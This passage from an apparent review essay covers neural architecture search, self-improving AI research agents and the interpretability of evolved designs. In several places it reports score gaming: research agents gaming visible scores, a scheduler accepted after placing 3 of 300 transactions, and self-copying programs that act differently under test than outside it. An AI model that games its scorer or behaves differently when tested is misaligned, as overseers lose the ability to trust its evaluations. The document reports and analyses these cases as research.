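output = x + α R(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that already flows through the network, R is the new branch and α is a single adjustable number. When the branch is inserted, α is 0, so the output equals x and the network behaves exactly as before. Khemais tested this on 1,600 output values and found that all of them were identical to the last bit. The branch must produce finite numbers, because in computer arithmetic zero times infinity gives an error value, which would then spread through the network.

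The new layer must also be able to learn. Let g be the gradient at the insertion point, which describes how the loss would change if each number there increased. The gradient for the gate is then

∂L/∂α = g · R(x)

Suppose g is (−0.4, 0.1), so the loss would fall if the first number increased and rise if the second did. A branch that outputs (1, 0) gives the gate a gradient of −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gate moves from 0 to 0.04 in the first training step, and the first number starts to increase. The weights inside the branch can't change in that step, because their gradient is multiplied by α, which is still 0, but they can change from the second step onwards.

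Another method has no adjustable gate and sets the branch's final weights to zero. Combining the two methods looks like extra caution but prevents any learning:

| Gate at insertion | Final weights of the branch | Network unchanged at first | Branch can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | yes | yes |
| no gate | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | yes | no |

In the last case, the gate gets no gradient because the branch outputs zero, and the branch gets none because the gate is zero. Khemais trained such a network for 600 steps, and both gradients stayed at exactly zero.

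### Finding what a network lacks

The agent in doubleAI's experiments has to find where a new layer would help and what that layer should compute. While working on nanochat, a small open-source language model, the agent devised a measure of unmet demand that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient. It uses this measure to rank candidate programs and inserts the highest-ranked one into the network.

In principle, one could measure such a demand with Khemais's formula, whatever the exact form of the phantom gradient. The gate's gradient depends only on g and the branch's output, so a program can calculate it for a layer not yet in the network. In the example above, a candidate that outputs (1, 0) has a gradient of −0.4, and one that outputs (0, 1) has 0.1. The first would lower the loss faster, so it meets a greater demand. This method takes one calculation per candidate instead of a whole training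 run, but it measures only the immediate benefit. A layer that helps at first may be less useful after another 10,000 steps.

Some of the resulting layers look strange to human designers. One calculates gradients of the network's internal representations while the network processes an input, and uses them to correct the network's recent errors. Gradients are ordinarily calculated only during training.

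Another experiment compared layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the start. doubleAI found that the timing mattered and sums up the result as "Evolution is mandatory", which implies that the layers have to be added during training. This is plausible, because a network may need certain help only after it has learned the easy patterns, and a layer present from the start may influence what it learns before then. But the effect could also come from the training method. Many methods scale each weight change by running averages of past gradients, which a newly inserted layer doesn't have. In a preliminary experiment with a single random seed, Khemais compared early and late insertion and traced most of the apparent effect of timing to these averages. A convincing comparison would have to control for them.

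### Untrained problem sizes and a model that changed itself

The clearest gain came on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that require a network to carry out classical algorithms such as sorting. A Transformer trained on certain problem sizes solved those but failed at the sizes in between, and training for twice as long did not help. Code layers grown during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent.

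A program that works at one size will usually work at others, so this improvement fits the argument for code layers. How much of the improvement comes from the network is less clear. The collection consists of textbook algorithms, which were almost certainly covered in the coding agent's training data. If a code layer contains most of an algorithm, the agent has supplied the solution and the network has only learned when to use it. That may be just as useful in practice, but it would not show that the method can find rules that were missing from the agent's training data. A test with newly invented algorithms could show whether it can.

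In the last experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and changed itself, using a code layer that reads the model's internal activity. Its accuracy on the 2026 problems of two mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64 to 71 percent. These contests have only a few dozen problems, so the gain may amount to a handful of additional correct answers. The gain was also in mathematics, not in the ability to write code layers. Still, the experiment goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in one respect, because the model changed its own internals.

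### How far this resembles evolution

Like an evolutionary search, the agent produces several candidates, ranks them and keeps the best, and its later changes build on earlier ones. But evolutionary search usually compares complete designs. EvoDeNSS, for example, trained every candidate from new random weights and scored the result. Here, the code layers all go into one network, and the agent ranks them by a signal from inside that network. The network keeps everything it has learned, which saves a great deal of computation. It also makes each result depend on the network's history, since a layer that helps at step 5,000 may do so because of what the network happened to learn earlier. With only one network, there is no other branch to return to if an early change turns out badly.

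Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, describe a system that borrows even more from biology but involves no search. A fixed budget flows backwards from the network's output, and each unit splits its share among the units below it in proportion to how much they contribute to it. Two units that contribute 3 and 1, for example, receive three quarters and one quarter. Every 100 training steps, the program removes units whose average share has fallen too low and lets the best-supplied ones divide.

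Division can also leave the network's output unchanged. If a unit has an outgoing weight of 0.8, the unit and an exact copy can each be given a weight of 0.4, which keeps the total the same. Jin and Li mostly used a mixture of copied and random weights, which changes the output slightly.

The experiments trained small networks on human-labelled images similar to handwritten digits, then on a narrower range of images. With the optimiser Adam, networks that could grow and shrink were 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than fixed ones and used 24 to 60 percent of the computation. Choosing at random which units to remove and divide gave no gain. With plain gradient descent, the smaller networks matched the fixed one on common images but did worse on rare ones.

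The rule does not use the loss or any other measure of performance. The method does not generate alternative designs or use a fitness score to choose between them. The structure still changes automatically throughout training, so a network can change its own structure without evolutionary search. A person can read the whole rule in a few equations, whereas the changes in doubleAI's experiments depend on what a language model writes.

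### Whether better systems are better at improving

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing improved agents. If it gets better at both, later improvements might come faster. Otherwise, improvements will probably become harder to find while the agent's ability to find them stays the same.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent then tries to improve programs on a fixed budget, and the outer loop scores it on hidden data. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best score. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs produced two and four improvements.

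The final agent matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. It tried several strategies side by side rather than always refining its best program, and it gave the language model short summaries instead of the full history. On a separate set of programming tasks, some agents gamed the score they could see. The final agent did this in 32 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the first agent.

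The outer agent in this run was Weco's own agent, which never changed, so the main experiment shows a fixed agent improving another one. To find out whether an evolved agent could do better, Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop. They tested this agent and Weco's in three runs each, starting from the same inner agent. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The evolved agent reached its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for this to count as evidence. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that doing enough runs to settle the question would cost too much.

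The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more positive result from a system called MetaRSI-v1. MetaRSI-v1 also compares two versions of the improving procedure from the same starting point and with equal budgets.

| Gain in points | Revised procedure | Original procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Second round | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Five rounds together | 26.2 | 20.7 |

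The revised procedure produced larger gains than the original, as recursive improvement requires, but the gains from both shrank over time. Over five rounds, the revised procedure averaged 5.2 points a round, less than its gain in the second round. The budgets also left out the computation used to revise the procedure, and the original might have narrowed the gap if it had received that computation too.

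*Hyperagents* measures the same ability differently. According to the survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues, it freezes a meta agent, has it produce a set number of new versions of a common starting agent, and records how much the best version improves on that agent. This separates skill at improving agents from skill at the task, but two meta agents that produce the same number of versions may use very different amounts of computation.

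Liu, Feng and colleagues conclude that a series of stronger agents does not by itself show that the mechanism that improves them has become stronger. They regard the existing comparisons as evidence for particular settings, not for improvement that keeps accelerating. A separate survey by Wu and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reaches nearly the same conclusion. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. They see the main constraints as the quality of the feedback, changes that interfere with each other and the lack of independent tests.

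## How far the result of a search can be predicted

Someone about to run a search may want to predict four things: the average score such searches reach, which candidate will win, what the winning design will look like, and how it will behave in conditions the search never tested. Someone who can predict one of these can't necessarily predict the others. People who follow marathons can often guess the winning time to within a few minutes without knowing who will win, and they couldn't predict from the time or the name how the winner would do in a mountain race.

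### The average score

Training a few random designs from a narrow search space takes little compute and can predict the score a search of that space will reach. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran three well-known search methods ten times each and compared the winners with ten random designs. None of the three methods is evolutionary. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, DARTS uses gradient descent on a weighted mixture of options, and NAO uses a model that predicts performance.

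| Method | Perplexity on a small text collection (lower is better) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17 |
| Random designs | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19 |

On text, the random designs did about as well as ENAS and DARTS and better than NAO. On images, all three searches beat the random designs by less than half a point. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperformed random sampling, although in their own tests, leads as large as those of ENAS and NAO on images would arise by chance at most one time in a hundred. The gains on images were still so small that anyone who had trained ten random networks could have predicted the average accuracy of all three searches to within half a point.

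This works because people had already restricted the space to designs that nearly all perform well, whereas other spaces contain many bad designs. NASBench-101 is a public table of 423,624 small image networks with the accuracy of each after training, so researchers can simulate a search by looking up the results. The average accuracy is 90.93 percent with a spread of 5.84, so researchers could learn little from a few random designs about how well a search will do. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that even the best of 2,000 random designs averaged only 93.66 percent on test images, compared with 94.18 for the design that a perfect search would have picked.

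Random search also needs enough computation for a fair comparison. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, note that earlier papers on text networks had compared their methods with one or eight random designs. They gave random search as much computation as DARTS and stopped weak candidates early, so it could try more than 300 designs. Its best design reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.85 percent, compared with 2.89 percent for ENAS. A 2026 survey, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, still describes random search as often matching or surpassing structured methods on a fixed budget.

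When a language model proposes the changes, the natural baseline is a set of independent samples from the same model, which Gideoni and colleagues found hard to beat on mathematical problems. Oved, Pony and colleagues argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) that most such comparisons still favour evolution, because they allow each method the same number of proposals. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and some earlier ones, so it is long and grows during the run. In 600 runs on five tasks, an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. A budget of 40 million tokens would therefore allow about 1,700 evolutionary proposals at 23,000 tokens each, or 8,000 independent samples at 5,000 each.

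With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, it won by 23 to 28 percent, because editing a good program kept producing better ones. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The margins may be underestimates, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. For architecture search, a fair comparison would also have to count training. ASI-ARCH used more than five GPU-hours per candidate, which probably cost more than the tokens used to write it.

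The result also depends on which language model proposes the changes. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks. Models that gave better answers without search generally achieved better final results, but some with nearly equal starting ability ended with very different results. The model that led after the first generation did not make the largest gains.

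In one study, how often a run improved on its own best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as starting ability did. This is partly circular, because a run that keeps raising its best score will tend to finish high. The frequency of improvement also can't be known before the search starts, though a short trial run might give an estimate. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

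### Ranking designs without labels

Predicting which network will be best means ranking the candidates before fully training them on the real task. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues ranked them by their performance on rotation prediction, which works only if networks rank in nearly the same order on that task as on labelled classification.

Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020), in *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, tested this with 500 architectures from each of two search spaces. They trained every architecture to classify labelled images and, separately, on three pretext tasks: recognising how far an image has been rotated, restoring the colours of a grey image and putting shuffled pieces back in order. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

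ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of architectures and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of architecture i. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five architectures rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with labels and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the rotation task. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high, but the architecture that ranks first on the rotation task ranks second with labels.

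Liu and colleagues typically measured correlations above 0.8. In one search space, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 even when the pretext task used CIFAR-10 and the labelled task used ImageNet. Training on CIFAR-10 with labels gave 0.90, about 0.1 higher. The researchers kept every architecture in that space within 20 percent of the size of a reference network, so size does not explain the agreement.

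If scores on the pretext task and the labelled task followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.8, the design that scored highest of 500 on the pretext task would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the labelled task. The best design on the labelled task would score about 3.0 above. Choosing designs by their pretext scores would therefore usually find a very good design, but often not the best one.

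Liu and colleagues also ran DARTS with each pretext task in place of labels. The resulting networks reached 75.7 to 75.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.3 when the search used labels. When the search used a much larger image collection, the pretext tasks gave the same range and labels gave 75.9. Searching by colour restoration on street scenes gave only 75.2, perhaps because most of the pixels in such scenes are grey. The DARTS results are weaker evidence than those from the 500 architectures, because random designs in the DARTS space do nearly as well as searched ones.

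A high correlation across a whole search space can also hide a lower one among the best designs, where a search spends much of its time. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared rankings after short and longer training. The correlation was 0.904 for 20 random designs and 0.734 for 20 that a trained search had selected. Those samples are small, but the result makes sense because good designs have similar scores, so a little noise can reorder them.

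More recent label-free methods have not clearly raised the correlation. *BossNAS Family* (Li, 2025) reports 0.78 and 0.76 for a self-supervised method, though in different search spaces.

### Cheaper rankings that fail

Even ordinary training can rank designs wrongly if it is short. After 300 passes over the text, four designs that Li and Talwalkar compared had validation perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0. After 3,600 passes, the perplexities ranged from 57.8 to 58.8, and the design that had ranked last now ranked second.

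Many searches save more time through weight sharing, in which all candidates take their weights from one large network. Yu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from separate training, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For text networks, tau was −0.004, no better than chance. For image networks it was 0.195, so about 60 percent of pairs were in the same order. When Yu and colleagues removed weight sharing and used the true accuracies from NASBench-101, the probability that ENAS would beat random search rose from 7 to 90 percent. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found weight sharing somewhat more useful in one setting, where a search guided by it had a 61 percent chance of beating random search in the same time.

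Some methods score a network without training it, using its initial activity. In *Beyond the Limits*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between such scores and accuracy can become negative as the number of convolutions grows. A search that relied on these scores would then favour the worse designs.

### Performance predictors

A performance predictor estimates a candidate's score from a description of its architecture. Each example it learns from requires training a network in full, so self-supervised pretraining serves mainly to reduce the number of examples it needs.

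Wei, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, used the similarity of two architectures as a pretext task:

similarity = exp(−d / v)

Here d is the distance between the encodings of the two architectures and v is the number of nodes. Identical architectures have a similarity of 1, and two seven-node architectures at a distance of 7 have a similarity of 0.37. A program can calculate this for any pair without training either network. Similar architectures tend to perform similarly, so a predictor that has already learned to estimate similarity needs fewer examples to learn to predict performance. The researchers also tried a contrastive version, which makes the representations of close architectures more alike and those of distant ones less alike.

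In the best cases, a pretrained predictor given 20 examples matched or beat an ordinary one given 200. Zhang and colleagues put the training time on CIFAR-10 at 17 hours per architecture, so avoiding 180 training runs would save about 127 GPU-days. The advantage shrank with more examples. On NASBench-101, the ordinary predictor overtook the one pretrained on similarity when both were trained for a long time on more than 150 examples.

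The effect on a search's final result was much smaller. The table shows average test errors on NASBench-101 when each method could look up 150 architectures.

| Search | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 6.42 |
| Regularized evolution | 6.32 |
| Evolution with an ordinary predictor | 5.83 |
| Evolution with a predictor pretrained on similarity | 5.85 |

Using a predictor lowered the error by about half a point, but pretraining it made no detectable difference at this budget. When the predictors stopped learning after 90 examples, the error was 5.90 without pretraining and 5.88 with it.

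The 2025 predictor from Zhang and colleagues learns to rank pairs of architectures. With 150 trained architectures, searches using it reached an average validation accuracy of 95.00 percent on NASBench-101, compared with 94.75 percent for the best predictor from Wei and colleagues and 94.19 percent for random search. These averages are over 100 runs, so the improvement is probably real. Both teams pretrained their predictors on most or all of the architectures in a finite list. Nobody can list every design that a language model might write, so forecasting the winner of a search like ASI-ARCH would take a different kind of predictor.

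### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Even with full training, measured scores contain noise, so a search that picks the highest score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose ASI-ARCH's 1,773 candidates were all equally good, and each score differed from the true value by a normally distributed error. A particular candidate would have about a 0.00034 chance of scoring more than 3.4 standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 1,773 did so would be about 45 percent. On average, the winner's score would be about 3.4 standard deviations too high.

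| Number of equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the best (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,773 | 3.4 |
| 25,000, as in the Primer search | 4.1 |

ASI-ARCH's benchmark average had a standard error of almost one point, so by this calculation luck could add about 3 points to the winner's measured accuracy. The best finalist's real gain at 1.3 billion weights was about 1 point. Luck probably added less than 3 points, because all candidates answered the same questions and the fitness score also included the training loss, which is less noisy.

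Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true quality is normally distributed with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the share of the winner's measured lead over the average that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the two variances are equal, half of the measured lead is real. The best of 1,773 candidates would then have a measured lead of 4.8σ over the average but a true lead of 2.4σ. This is probably one reason most of Population Evolution's gains shrank in full training.

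Retesting the winner on fresh data removes the error that came from the old test questions, because the new noise did not influence the selection and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. In the example with equal candidates, the winner's average lead in a retest would be zero. A network may also have had lucky starting weights, which new questions do not correct for, so a fair test of the design requires training it again with a new random seed.

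The bias returns if researchers use the retest to choose again. Among five equally good finalists, the best retest score is too high by 1.2 standard deviations on average. They would need a third set of data to score the final winner, or they could report all five scores. Retesting also cannot bring back a better candidate that the search discarded. On NASBench-101, the architecture with the best validation score has a test error of 5.77 percent, according to Wei and colleagues, while the best available has 5.68 percent.

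Retesting will not expose a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scoring, because the candidate benefits from the same flaw each time. In one of the comparisons by Oved and colleagues, evolution appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06 at scheduling database transactions. The winning program had placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had accepted it. When the researchers counted only programs that placed all 300, the factor fell to 1.02.

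### What the winner will look like

Many different designs have similar scores, so a rough prediction of the winner's score reveals little about its structure. When Yu and colleagues ran the three methods on NASBench-101 with weight sharing, the best network they found had an accuracy of 93.33 percent and ranked 19,552nd in the benchmark, where the top network had 95.06 percent. A correct prediction that the winner would come within 1.8 points of the top would still have left almost 20,000 possible designs.

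The most direct way to find out whether a search tends to produce the same design is to repeat it. Yu and colleagues did this in a space of 32 text networks. In ten runs, ENAS returned the same network every time, so one run would have been enough to predict the result of the next. The networks chosen by DARTS and NAO depended on the random seed. None of the three methods found the best network in any run.

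The results of larger searches vary more. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own best search with new seeds, it produced a different design with a test perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. Researchers run most searches that need a lot of compute only once or, as with ASI-ARCH, three times.

The general features of a search's result are easier to predict than its exact design. The depth of EvoDeNSS's supervised networks changed with the amount of labelled data, and Primer kept the overall layout of the Transformer it started from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that successful language-model proposers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space. The novelty of their proposals did not predict the final score. The best guess is therefore probably that the winner of such a search will be a modest variation on a strong early design.

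### Rankings that change with scale

A design that does better than others in small models may not do better in larger ones. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models from ten families of architecture, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which the 2019 search produced. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on labelled examples.

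| Size | Transformer: weights | Transformer: score | Evolved Transformer: weights | Evolved Transformer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 56.9 | 19 million | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 65.3 | 79 million | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 74.0 | 218 million | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million | 78.3 | 1.0 billion | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 2.2 billion | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer scored higher than the ordinary Transformer at the two smallest sizes and lower at the rest. It had more weights at those two sizes, which may explain why it scored higher there. The extra weights do not explain the reversal, because it also had more weights at the large size and still scored lower. All the models used the same training settings, which may have suited the ordinary Transformer best. But Tay and colleagues found similar reversals in other model families, and several designs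 that matched the Transformer when small improved much less than it did with more computation.

A simple model shows why such reversals are hard to foresee. Loss often falls as a power of the computation C, so two designs might have losses of a₁C^(−b₁) and a₂C^(−b₂). Suppose design 1 starts with a 2 percent advantage, meaning that the other's loss is 1.02 times as high, but design 2 improves faster. They draw level when computation has grown by a factor of

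1.02^(1/(b₂ − b₁))

If b₁ is 0.045 and b₂ is 0.050, this happens after a 52-fold increase. If b₁ is 0.048, it takes a 20,000-fold increase, which may be more than anyone plans to use. A small difference in the exponent can therefore determine whether the small-scale winner still wins at full size. A test at one size cannot measure the exponent, so a useful forecast needs precise measurements at several sizes.

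More recent work supports the general form of these curves, but the exponents still have to be measured by experiment. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) found the same set of scaling laws in different architectures and datasets, with exponents that depended on details such as the training algorithm.

Some designs lose their early lead as training data grows, because models can learn from the data what the design had built in. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how closely activity inside image networks matches activity in the visual system of primates. Convolutional networks matched it better when data was limited, but training on larger datasets eventually reduced the differences between architectures. A search that uses short training runs may likewise favor a structure that builds in something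 the full-size model would learn from its data anyway.

### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of behaviour

Even if well-measured exponents let someone predict a large model's pretraining loss exactly, they still couldn't tell from that loss what the model would be able to do. Three of the models that Tay and colleagues trained had the same loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 5, but very different scores after further training. The three included the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part of the model that reads the input. The scores came from GLUE, an older set of language tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

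| Model | Weights | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.86 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

As the MLP-Mixer grew from 67 million to 2.86 billion weights, its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61, but its GLUE score fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Someone who forecast the loss perfectly and assumed that the GLUE score would improve with it would have wrongly predicted a rise.

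An average loss can hide a weakness in one ability, as with retrieval in linear models. SuperGLUE tasks often require a model to compare one part of the input with another, and Tay and colleagues say some designs without attention are poorly equipped to do this. Variants that changed little in the Transformer scaled similarly to it, so the risk is greatest when a search can replace the main mechanism.

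Of the four predictions, the prediction of the average score has the strongest evidence, provided that someone has measured random designs or independent samples from the same space. Rankings that take little compute can narrow the field to a group of good candidates but can't reliably identify the winner, and only the outline of the winner's structure can be predicted. Its behaviour in new conditions is the hardest to predict, so people have to train the winning design at the size they intend to use and test it on the tasks that matter to them.

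## Whether an evolved structure can be understood by inspection

If people can't predict how a winning design will behave in new conditions, they may try to find out by examining how it works. An electronic circuit evolved in the 1990s resisted explanation, and it is the classic example of why evolved designs have a reputation for being too strange to understand this way. Later cases are more mixed.

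### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran an evolutionary search on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The search set 1,800 bits that determined what each cell in a 10 × 10 corner of the chip computed and how it passed signals to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

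Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which a human designer would use to time the incoming wave. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and a signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure a period about 200,000 times longer than the delay of any cell. Each candidate ran on the real chip for five seconds, and its fitness was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits, the best circuit's output changed cleanly with the tone.

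Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Tracing every wire that could lead to the output ruled out about half of the 100 cells. Next, a program fixed cells at a constant value, one after another, and left them fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary, and some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. Fixing one such cell, whose output was not connected to anything, severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A complete wiring diagram would therefore have left out part of the mechanism.

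The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly within about 5°C of the 31°C at which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Moving the design to another corner of the same chip lowered its fitness by about 7 percent, and another 100 generations of evolution restored it. In later tests, the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

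Researchers have since explained more of the circuit. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of important signals and seem to alter their delays slightly. The timing itself is still unexplained. While the input is high, all activity in the circuit stops within tens of nanoseconds, yet the output afterwards depends on how long the input stayed high. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. Even without explaining the timing, the researchers could conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after running normally for a long time, because it returns to the same state in every cycle of the input.

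Thompson's circuit is a poor guide to neural networks in one respect, because it exploited physical effects that its description did not include. A network's code and weights determine its output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A program can also record every number a network computes without disturbing it, whereas probing Thompson's circuit sometimes stopped it from working. All the information about an evolved network is therefore available, and the difficulty lies in interpreting it.

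### Fitness met in unintended ways

Some evolved designs are hard to predict but easy to understand afterwards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of searches that met the fitness measure in ways the researchers had not intended. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for the short time the program measured. In another, a search was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the search found a program that returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

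A third case involved small programs that copy themselves. The researcher wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy faster, so the system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Programs evolved that did not copy in the test environment but copied quickly outside it.

Thompson faced a similar gap. A circuit that just copied its input to its output should have scored zero, but the measuring equipment's readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7 percent, so copying circuits got a small positive score. The search could not get past them until Thompson corrected the scoring formula.

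Selection finds such gaps because it acts only on the score. Suppose one mutation in 5,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. A person who tries ten designs will almost certainly miss it, but a search that tries 25,000, as Primer's did, has a better than 99 percent chance of producing it at least once. The candidate becomes a parent because of its high score, and its descendants can exploit the flaw more effectively. A small flaw is enough if exploiting it raises the score more easily than doing the intended task.

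Anyone who reads the "repaired" sorting program or looks at the falling creatures can see what is wrong. Watching the self-copying programs in the test environment would have been misleading, but reading their code might have shown how they really behaved. Inspection is most valuable in cases like this, where the behaviour under test can't be trusted.

### Networks evolved by choosing pictures

There is also evidence that evolution can produce networks that are unusually easy to understand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network draws one picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputting its colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the most interesting as parents, and a version of NEAT then altered the weights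 and connections of the chosen networks. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. The site set no target, and its users found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

These networks are easy to inspect because every hidden unit produces one number per pixel, which a program can display as a picture. An observer can therefore see every unit's whole behaviour at once, which is impossible with a language model.

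Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw each of the three images. Gradient descent failed on the skull's original evolved wiring in all three attempts, so they converted the wiring into ordinary layers that compute exactly the same function. They then gave a copy of this layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps. The two skulls look identical, but the networks draw them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output.

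The difference matters when the weights change. Some units in these networks compute

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

where x is the horizontal position. At x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the result is the same, about 0.56. If the later layers receive x only through g, the picture is symmetric whatever their weights are. A network that has learned the left and right sides separately can draw the same picture, but a change to the weights for one side leaves the other as it was.

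Kumar and colleagues checked this by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the image.

| Image | Evolved network | Copy trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens and closes the mouth, another makes an eye wink | Changes distort the whole image |
| Butterfly | The wings change together | Changes often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | Changing the apple's size also changes the stem |

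Researchers call the internal organisation of the evolved networks a unified factored representation, meaning that each regularity appears once and separate features have separate controls. They call the other kind of organisation fractured and entangled. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the patterns inside the network trained to produce a butterfly image as asymmetric and full of fine detail unrelated to a butterfly's shape.

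The order in which the features appeared may explain this. In the skull's lineage, symmetry arose between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image, and nothing in that objective favored finding the symmetry first. Lineage also helped explain Thompson's circuit, because the earliest ancestor that responded to frequency showed a simpler form of the mechanism. Keeping an evolved system's ancestors gives its designer evidence about how it works that ordinary training rarely provides.

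### Objections and the question of scale

A trained network may store a tidy feature as a combination of many units, so that no single unit shows it. To test this, Kumar and colleagues recombined the units along the directions in which their activity varied most, but this made the trained skull only slightly more orderly. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still fell apart. They also checked whether the unusual mixture of activation functions had handicapped gradient descent, but networks that used only ReLU were disorganised too.

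Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The study covers three images out of thousands, and the researchers judged order mainly by eye. They chose which weight changes to print, though they published all of them. The comparison also somewhat favours the evolved networks, because each evolved network drew its own image, while the copy had to reproduce that image with a structure derived from the same network.

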